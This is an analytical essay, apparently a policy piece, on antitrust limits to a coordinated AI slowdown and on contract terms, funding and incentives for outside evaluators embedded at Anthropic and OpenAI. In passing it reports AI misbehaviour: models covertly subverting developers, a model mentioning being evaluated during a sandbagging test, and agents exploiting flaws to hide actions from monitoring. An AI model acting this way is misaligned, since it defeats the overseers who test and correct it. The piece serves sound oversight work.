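So far, the reported disputes in the AI case have been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case. That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an agreement or, if so, whether it was illegal.

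The developers also face the opposite demand. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop them and Meta from developing or releasing new models, as Tom's Guide reported in *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. A court-ordered halt would avoid the antitrust problem because the developers would not have to agree with one another.

### The prospects for an exemption

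The White House has shown little support for Amodei's waiver. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In late September, he and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

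The president's involvement would not by itself protect the companies if they used the accord to agree on a slowdown. In a 1940 case about petrol prices, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. Developers need a statute to protect them from customers' lawsuits, and Felstead warned in March that gridlock in Congress would make one difficult to pass.

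He nevertheless argues for clearer rules, because uncertainty can deter companies from agreements that a court would have allowed. He suggests this may be why Anthropic and OpenAI tested only each other's public models in 2025. A wish to protect commercial secrets would explain that choice equally well, so the exercise is weak evidence that antitrust law deterred them.

Felstead's most ambitious proposal is to amend the NCRPA so that developers could jointly limit output in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered harmful capability. The limits would be temporary and open to review. He also proposes an exemption for sharing information about the dangers of frontier models, based on a 2015 law that exempted exchanges about cyberattacks. The quickest change would be for the agencies to state in new guidelines that they will judge genuine safety research under the rule of reason.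 The guidelines would reduce the risk of a government case, but courts hearing private suits would not have to follow them.

### Safety as a cover for collusion

Critics reply that companies can use safety as an excuse to protect their profits. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. If meeting a safety standard cost $50m for each model, a developer with $10bn in annual revenue would spend 0.5% of it on one model, while a developer with $100m would spend 50%. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also argues that expensive rules would stifle new companies.

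An agreement on speed could benefit even companies of equal size. Under the common rule in Gan's model, developers would do very little capability research and could use most of their computing power to serve paying customers, who would wait much longer for better models. A cartel might want the same rule as developers who sincerely feared a catastrophe, so a court could not tell from the rule alone which group had adopted it.

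Joint research can also need some scrutiny. In 1969 the US government sued the major American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the technology, and the carmakers settled that year. But joint research is easier to keep within competition law than a speed limit, because each company can keep the right to do its own research and adopt the results early. A speed limit works only if the companies give up that kind of freedom.

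The case for an exemption is therefore strongest for test methods and warnings about dangerous flaws, which developers can share without agreeing on prices or release dates. They already share some of this information under existing law. The remaining legal risk adds to the cost of a deal and may discourage developers from sharing information about unreleased models. They could reduce that risk by notifying the authorities and letting each company decide when to release its models.

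An exemption for speed limits would need much closer public supervision, because the companies that decided when to slow down could profit from the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Embedded evaluators could check whether a danger was real, but the developers would still choose how much competition to give up.

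Amodei has since put more emphasis on legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed a law that would require testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Anthropic also took some first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. Competition law generally allows competitors to campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them. If Congress passed Amodei's proposal, the speed limits would also bind developers that had refused to join a private agreement.

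## Writing access terms that let outsiders check the work

A developer can give outside evaluators access without an antitrust exemption, but writing a contract that the evaluators can enforce is harder. If the developer provides an old version of a model or leaves out important documents, the evaluators must be able to show that it breached the contract.

### What a contract can enforce

Economists distinguish what the parties to a contract can observe from what they can verify, meaning prove to an outsider such as a court or an arbitrator. Suppose a developer has promised to finish every safety test, and an evaluator hears one of its engineers admit that the team stopped a test early because it was going badly. Both sides now know that the developer broke its promise. But if the developer later denies it and the evaluator has no record of the test, an arbitrator can only guess whom to believe,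 so the promise is almost unenforceable.

Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of incomplete contracts in the 1980s. No contract can provide for everything, so they asked who decides the matters it leaves open. Normally the owner of the asset does. The developer owns the model, so if the contract doesn't mention a version that turns out to be important, the developer decides whether the evaluator sees it.

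Some promises a developer might make are much easier to prove than others, as three examples show. The easiest of the three to prove is "We ran the test." The test software, the computing records and dated logs of every run would satisfy most arbitrators. The developer could still run a test 20 times and report only the best result, so the contract should require it to register each test in advance and keep all the logs.

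A developer that says "we tested the model we use" has to prove that the two models are the same. A model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, and software can calculate a short fingerprint that changes if any of the numbers change. If the tested model and the one on the developer's servers have the same fingerprint, they are almost certainly identical. The evaluator has to watch or repeat the calculation, because the developer could otherwise supply the same fingerprint twice. A match doesn't show whether the filters, instructions and tools around the model are the same, and these also affect what it does. The contract also has to define "use", because the developer's employees may be working with a more capable model than its customers have.

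No record can prove that "the model is safe". Suppose an evaluator runs 3,000 independent tests and the model never does anything dangerous. The highest failure rate p that is still consistent with this result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is given by

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

A model that carries out a million tasks a day could then fail up to 1,000 times a day. The evaluator would need three million clean runs to bring that limit down to one failure a day, and even those would cover only situations like the ones tested.

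A contract can replace a general promise of safety with narrower claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains four, all about subversion (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions). The claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single documented attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but to confirm it, Apollo would need complete records and a reliable way to search them.

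### Choosing the models and the depth of access

Developers made two sets of agreements in the autumn of 2026 that illustrate the choices in writing access terms. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November, OpenAI made agreements with Apollo, METR, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each of these agreements has its own subject and limits.

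The first term to settle is which models the evaluator can examine. Evaluators want the newest internal ones, because some of the worst problems could arise before release. Apollo Research gives the example of a misaligned model that tries to corrupt its successor. Granting this access gives the developer an earlier warning but exposes its most valuable secrets. Developers have sometimes agreed to it anyway. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning.

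It also matters who chooses the models. OpenAI agreed to let METR examine its largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. "Largest" is a good contract term because computing records can show which run it was, so OpenAI cannot substitute one that it expects to look better. Apollo will see "selected" models and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. If the developer makes the selection, it can leave out those it expects to look bad. A contract could instead require the developer to let the evaluator pick some at random from a full list.

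The next term is depth of access. An evaluator that can only send prompts to a finished model sees little more than a customer does. Earlier checkpoints let it find out when a behaviour began, and the training data lets it look for the cause. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, which also studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model may do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, but only the training data and logs can show whether its developer trained it to pass that test.

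Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information. They proposed a common way of describing levels of access, because the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. A private contract that used the same word would be equally vague, so contracts should list the checkpoints, logs and datasets that the evaluator may open.

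Deeper access makes leaks more damaging, particularly when an evaluator works for several rivals, as METR does. Developers can reduce this risk by controlling where the work takes place. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026 to examine the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers had an OpenAI escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These precautions protect the developer but leave the evaluator with no evidence of its own in a dispute. An independent custodian could hold a sealed copy of the logs for an arbitrator to open.

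Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, the design of the network, from METR. METR can probably judge most behaviour without it, but the architecture could matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people and monitoring software cannot read.

### Time, computing power and people

Evaluators are already short of testing time. A contract can help by starting the testing period only when access works and extending the deadline if the developer replaces the model. It should also reserve computing power, because the number of runs limits what a clean result can show. With 1,500 clean runs instead of 3,000, the highest plausible failure rate in the earlier example doubles to 0.2%. Repeated runs become expensive when tests are more complicated. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several of the agents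 on one hacking benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in model use.

A developer may prefer a fixed evaluation period because testing takes computing power that it could use for research or customers, and a long evaluation may delay its release. Apollo has four months at OpenAI, while Transluce has six weeks, with another eight planned for early 2027. Evaluators also need to return, since changes to an AI system can make a correct finding misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn. They recommend that each finding be published with the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it during the review.

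Documents and interviews provide evidence that a model's answers cannot, such as whether anyone acted on an alarming test result. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it received existing internal documents and written answers to questions, and it interviewed important employees. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of Anthropic's own internal review. A document written before the evaluator arrived is usually stronger evidence than an answer written for the evaluator, because its author had less reason to make the company look good to outsiders. But the evaluator may not know which documents to request until an employee mentions them.

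That makes access to staff valuable, but developers have reason to be nervous about it, because an employee may reveal an unrelated product or repeat a rumour as fact. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic lets its staff talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about certain protected subjects. OpenAI approves the employees Apollo may talk to in advance. Apollo can suggest names, but if someone not on the list approaches its evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

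The evaluators at OpenAI also cannot read its internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised both restrictions in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

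Apollo's contract also bars it from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it also means Apollo may be unable to report a serious failure that an honest employee describes. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, though they might not learn what it was.

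### Publication and redaction

A developer that pays for deep-access testing but doesn't allow publication can still use the findings to fix its models. Customers, rivals and the public gain much less, since they have to take the developer's word for the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that outside evaluators can help with this problem. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators who publish their reasoned conclusions.

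Outside checking works only if the developer cannot choose which conclusions are published. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

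The right to discuss redactions does little harm to the developer if the redactions are honest. It discourages dishonest ones, because METR could announce that Anthropic had removed something important for a bad reason. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, it read the unredacted version, then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons. For the exercise with four developers, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such statements take little effort to write and help readers judge how much they are missing.

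The summer exercise at OpenAI had weaker terms. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI's November terms with Apollo are better because Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI may still remove some of the evidence behind a finding, which would give readers less reason to believe Apollo's conclusion.

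Delaying a report can do as much harm as redacting it. Withholding details of a flaw makes sense while the developer fixes it, but if a model goes on sale in March and the report comes out in September, customers may already have moved to the next version. OpenAI can ask its embedded evaluators to delay publication. A contract could allow 30 days for an ordinary review and a fixed extension if a security flaw is still unrepaired, after which the evaluator may publish. An arbitrator who has signed a confidentiality agreement could settle disputes over individual passages.

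### After a bad finding

Under their contract, METR and Redwood spent three weeks at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI later said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for them.

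The simplest remedy is to give the evaluator a right to repeat the test. The contract could give the developer two weeks to answer a serious finding in writing, and let the evaluator test the fix before the developer says the problem is solved. Retesting takes staff time from both sides, but if the fix works, the developer gets credible evidence of that.

A stronger term would stop the developer from releasing the model, or using it internally, until the repair passed. This would give the evaluator real influence over safety, but it would also make mistakes expensive. If a delay costs the developer $5m a day, a false alarm that takes ten days to resolve costs it $50m, far more than most evaluations cost. The developer will then want a narrow definition of a serious finding, such as a named safeguard failing in more than a stated share of runs. It may also fight harder over the initial scope,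 because an evaluator cannot find a problem in a model it never sees. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. As a compromise, a contract could require the evaluator to send serious findings directly to the developer's board and require the board to record its decision.

### The power to end access

The developer's greatest leverage over an evaluator is its freedom not to invite the evaluator back. Suppose an evaluator values another year of access at $2m, and believes that softening a harsh report would cut its chance of losing that access from 30% to 10%. Softening the report is then worth $400,000 to the evaluator, even if the developer has made no threat. Money from the developer can have a similar effect, but even an evaluator with independent funding would face this pressure, because it cannot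 examine the model without access.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing, cannot stop developers from using future access in this way. He adds that its employment check does not cover pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, an evaluator receives a generous offer from the company he is assessing, worries that a bad report will lose him both the job and the next invitation, and decides to be favourable.

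A ban on retaliation would be hard to enforce. A developer that doesn't renew a contract can cite its budget or a change of priorities, and the evaluator may know the real reason but be unable to prove it. Terms that don't depend on motive are easier to enforce. The contract could run for three years and let the developer end it early only for listed causes, such as a leak. The evaluator could keep its right to publish after termination. The developer could also agree not to hire the evaluator's staff for a year after each report. These terms would reduce the developer's flexibility, and it would be stuck for longer with an evaluator that did poor work. They also postpone the problem, since the evaluator will start to worry about renewal again near the end of the three years.

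Evaluators have some bargaining power too. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open during its negotiations with evaluators, according to a person familiar with the talks. A developer that has publicly promised independent scrutiny will be embarrassed if respected evaluators refuse its terms or explain why they left.

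### How the agreements compare with the forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, set out five requirements before either company had announced its terms. The requirements are a useful standard for comparing the two sets of agreements, although some signatories were evaluators, who would benefit from better terms.

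| The forum's condition | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their own reports | Anthropic says evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially | Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Only METR has the deepest access | Four evaluators cover different subjects |
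| Public findings, with limited and temporary redactions | No veto, and METR can criticise redactions | OpenAI can redact evidence and ask for delays, but not remove a finding merely for being unfavourable |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | The lack of a veto protects the report but not METR's future access | The limit on redactions protects findings but not future access |
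| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Close, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Agreed models, documents and employees, with no access to Slack |

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to the forum's conditions on access and publication but still falls short. The forum would exempt only sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, while Anthropic also withholds its architecture and legally privileged material. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish its review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

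OpenAI does better on the number of evaluators with access to its internal work. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's scope was narrower than METR had proposed, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's role looks more like contract research than independent assessment, though the work could still make the models safer and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

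The limits may also prevent Apollo from answering its main questions. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale thought this could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* explains, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it looks bad. An outsider would find it hard to show OpenAI's real reason for withholding something. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement, and Apollo was able to complain about them.

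Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired also criticised the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access and are not hired to do a specific job. Korbak's experience gives his criticism some weight, though he was also in a dispute with the company. But a specific job makes it easier for an arbitrator to tell whether the developer supplied what the job required. The best contract might guarantee evaluators a list of evidence for each claim and a general right to follow up whatever they discover.

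### When access does not produce proof

Even an evaluator with an employee's access may not be able to predict how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, said results become less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools and then to several agents, because each step adds sources of variation. One agent's harmless response may cause harm when another agent acts on it.

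Results can also fail to carry over in the other direction. Chen and colleagues cite a METR trial in which programmers took longer to finish their work with AI tools, although people had expected the tools to save time. The trial used older tools, so it is weak evidence about today's agents, but it is still a good reason to check a laboratory score against real use before relying on it in a contract.

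Testing is also harder when models suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Apollo found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being evaluated in 33% of runs in one version of a test for deliberate underperformance, according to eWeek's *AI Caught 'Scheming' on Ethics Test*. Models that did not write out their reasoning mentioned it in 1% of runs or fewer under similar conditions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and an evaluator that cannot rule this out has much less evidence than it seems to have. Suppose the evaluator finds no failures in 3,000 runs, but the model raises the possibility of a test in 90% of them. If the evaluator discards those runs, only 300 remain, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.1% (3/3,000) to 1% (3/300). Even the 1% figure assumes that the model suspected nothing in the runs where it did not mention a test.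 Records of the model's ordinary work inside the company can help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test during that work. A contract that covers only purpose-built tests would exclude those records.

Agents produce far more text than people can read, so the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach used other AI agents to search the records for harmful actions. Chen and colleagues note that these tools need evaluation too. If a search tool has a 20% chance of missing each harmful action, independently of the others, it has less than a 1% chance of missing all three when the records contain three, but a 20% chance of finding nothing when they contain only one. An agreement about monitoring should therefore specify how the evaluator will measure the search tool's error rate, perhaps by hiding known examples in the records.

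Missing documents are harder to detect than missed actions, because an evaluator cannot easily search for a document it doesn't suspect exists. The contract can require the developer to keep an index of its tests, training runs and incidents. If the index lists 40 incidents and the evaluator receives 37 files, the evaluator can prove that three are missing. It still would not learn of an incident the developer never recorded, unless an employee spoke up. The public usually cannot see the records, however complete they are. METR tries to mark where its conclusions rest on nonpublic evidence, so that readers know when they are relying on its judgement.

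### Grading the evidence

The phrase "independently evaluated" could describe a few days of prompting or months of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor takes less of the company's information on trust and examines the company's systems, procedures and risks as a whole, rather than mainly assessing a particular system.

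| Level | What it provides | Brundage and colleagues' assessment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best existing practice | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More nonpublic information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

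METR's access at Anthropic looks like a step towards AAL-2, since it covers the company's practices as well as its models. Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm what employees say, which puts its access closer to the lower end of the scale, at least for findings that depend on those conversations. Neither company has given its evaluators enough access to rule out a determined effort to deceive them. No evaluator can deliver AAL-4 today, even if a contract promises it.

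The level describes the strength of an audit, but the evaluator still has to report on each claim. If it can only answer yes or no, it has to force uncertain cases into one or the other. Suppose an evaluator examines ten safety claims, confirms six, refutes one and lacks the evidence to judge three. The developer could truthfully announce that the evaluator found a problem with only one claim in ten. The developer could also have withheld documents to reduce the number of problems the evaluator found.

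One proposal is to treat "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that AI companies have promised, and this would be one way. An evaluator might report, for example, that it had confirmed six claims, refuted one and could not settle three, and give the reason in each case. Financial auditors already do something similar. If they cannot get enough evidence about a company's accounts, and the gap could be serious and widespread, they issue a "disclaimer of opinion", which means investors should not treat the audit as support for the accounts.

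The finding would have more effect if the contract attached a consequence to it. For example, a developer might agree to release a model only after the evaluator has confirmed certain claims. The developer would then have a reason to produce the evidence, since withholding a document would delay the release, and the evaluator would not have to prove that anyone had hidden it. Under a contract that blocked release only if the evaluator refuted a claim, withholding a document might speed up the release.

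Developers could reasonably object that "insufficient evidence" is too convenient a verdict for evaluators. An evaluator that never confirms anything can never be wrong, and evidence about AI is rarely complete. If nearly every report ended with this verdict, customers would learn to ignore it. The parties can limit its overuse by agreeing at the start what would settle each claim, such as a number of test runs, a set of logs and a maximum error rate for the search tool. The developer then knows what to keep, and if the evidence meets the agreed standard but the evaluator still finds it insufficient, the evaluator has to explain why.

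## Paying for tests without buying the result

An evaluator with all the evidence it needs can still write a lenient report because the developer pays the evaluator. In an auditee-pays model, the company being examined chooses and pays its examiner. Financial auditors usually work this way, and so do the AI evaluators that developers commission.

### How payment bends a report

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem. If it leaves the problem out of its report, the developer will give it $500,000 in further work, but it will lose $10m in business if anyone finds out. The evaluator can expect to make more money by leaving the problem out if the chance of exposure is below 5%. Exposure may be unlikely, because a dangerous model can go years without causing an accident. Even after an accident, the evaluator can say that nobody could have foreseen it with the methods available. Penalties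 can also be small. Scholl notes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, faced a fine of $745,000.

The client can also shop around, which distorts results even if every examiner is honest. If careful evaluators each have a 20% chance of missing a certain flaw, a developer that hires three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49% chance of getting one that misses the flaw (1 − 0.8³), assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this. They would also make auditors disclose their financial relationships and make people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer.

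### What an honest certifier would reveal

A certifier that never lies may still choose to tell buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard.

For example, four developers sell models worth $1m, $2m, $3m and $4m to a customer, depending on how safe they are. Customers cannot tell the models apart and assume any model without a certificate is the worst one. If the certifier gives all four models the same certificate, each sells for the average value, $2.5m. The certificate raises each model's price by $1.5m, so the certifier can charge each developer almost that much and collect nearly $6m. Customers learn nothing about which model is safer. If the certifier published the exact values and charged everyone the same fee, it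 could collect at most $4m, from a $2m fee that only the developers of the two best models would pay.

The certifier could also make $6m from exact certificates by charging more for better ones: nothing for the $1m model, then $1m, $2m and $3m for the others. But a certifier that earns more from higher grades is tempted to inflate them. Credit rating agencies made this mistake before the 2008 financial crisis, and New York's attorney general then got them to accept payment up front, whatever rating they gave. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove that an honest certifier can earn the same profit from flat fees, as in this example, but does so by making its certificates less informative. A contract that sets a flat fee for an AI test should therefore also specify what the report must contain.

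Developers prefer vague certificates too. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. In the paper's model, a higher pass mark would leave buyers better informed and waste less money on testing.

Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, argue that sellers should pay for certification, even though customers want the truth. When sellers can buy certificates, buyers become suspicious of a product without one, whereas buyers who have to pay for the check themselves learn nothing about a product if they decide not to have it checked.

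A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from their uncertainty. Suppose a customer can buy a model for $2.5m, and it is worth $4m if it is safe and $1m if it isn't. If the customer thinks the two cases are equally likely, a test is worth up to $750,000, because half the time it prevents a $1.5m loss. If the customer is already 90% sure that the model is safe, the test is worth only $150,000. Stahl and Strausz show that a certifier in this position sets its price so that buyers stay as uncertain as possible.

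They assume that the certifier always reports honestly, deliberately setting aside the risk that a seller corrupts it. Their argument is therefore a reason to doubt that customer payment solves everything, but not a defence of the auditee-pays model. They also found that buyer-paid certification can be better for society if a subsidy keeps its price below cost.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But certifiers who are able to cheat may compete by being lenient.

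### Car inspections and credit ratings

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price fixed by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Most of the garages also do repairs, so a loyal customer is worth far more to them than the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each extra rival led a facility to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

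Garages do not choose their locations at random, and the cars in busy areas might have been cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's age, mileage and model. They also found that facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate because the rules tolerated more missing data. AI evaluators have much more discretion than a mechanic running a standard computer check, so they may have more room to be lenient.

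Fixing the price did not solve the problem, because drivers could still choose the garage. Licensing did not solve it either, although in 2010 the state inspected the facilities nearly 7,000 times, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

Credit rating agencies faced similar pressure before 2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to grade them. Scholl writes that if an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank would take it to a more compliant agency. The government had approved the agencies, but an agency that refused to give banks the grades they wanted would have lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away and never threatened its survival. Many investors relied on AAA grades that did not reflect the real risk.

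Research on the agencies supports this account. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings rose when a third agency entered the bond market. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study assigned agencies to companies at random, so other explanations remain possible.

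### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in India provides stronger evidence, because researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire themselves. Auditors could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

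Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
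- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in their smoke, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limits. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting more honest firms.

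The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly because of cleaner waste water. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. Duflo and colleagues think this was because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme cases. It threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300.

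The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also be too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding.

### What a private pool could copy

AI developers could adopt random assignment, flat fees, repeat tests and accuracy pay by contract. In the earlier example, a 20% chance that a repeat test would reveal the omitted problem gives the evaluator an expected loss of $2m, compared with a gain of $500,000. Accuracy pay would be harder to copy because two evaluators can honestly disagree about a model that behaves differently from one conversation to the next, whereas two chemists measuring the same waste water should get similar results. A bonus for matching the second evaluator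 could also discourage the first from reporting an unusual danger. Accuracy pay would work best for standard tests with fixed scoring.

Other parts of the experiment depended on the state. Gujarat's factories risked closure if they did not submit an audit. The regulator also made them accept the auditor assigned to them, and punished some for what the audit revealed. Developers would have to agree to all these conditions themselves. The researchers raised the money for the central fund, so the experiment provides no evidence that companies would pay into one voluntarily.

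### Six ways to pay for AI testing

CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators that AI companies had promised to embed. The main funding options are below, and some can be combined.

| Method | What the evaluator has reason to do | Weak point | AI example |
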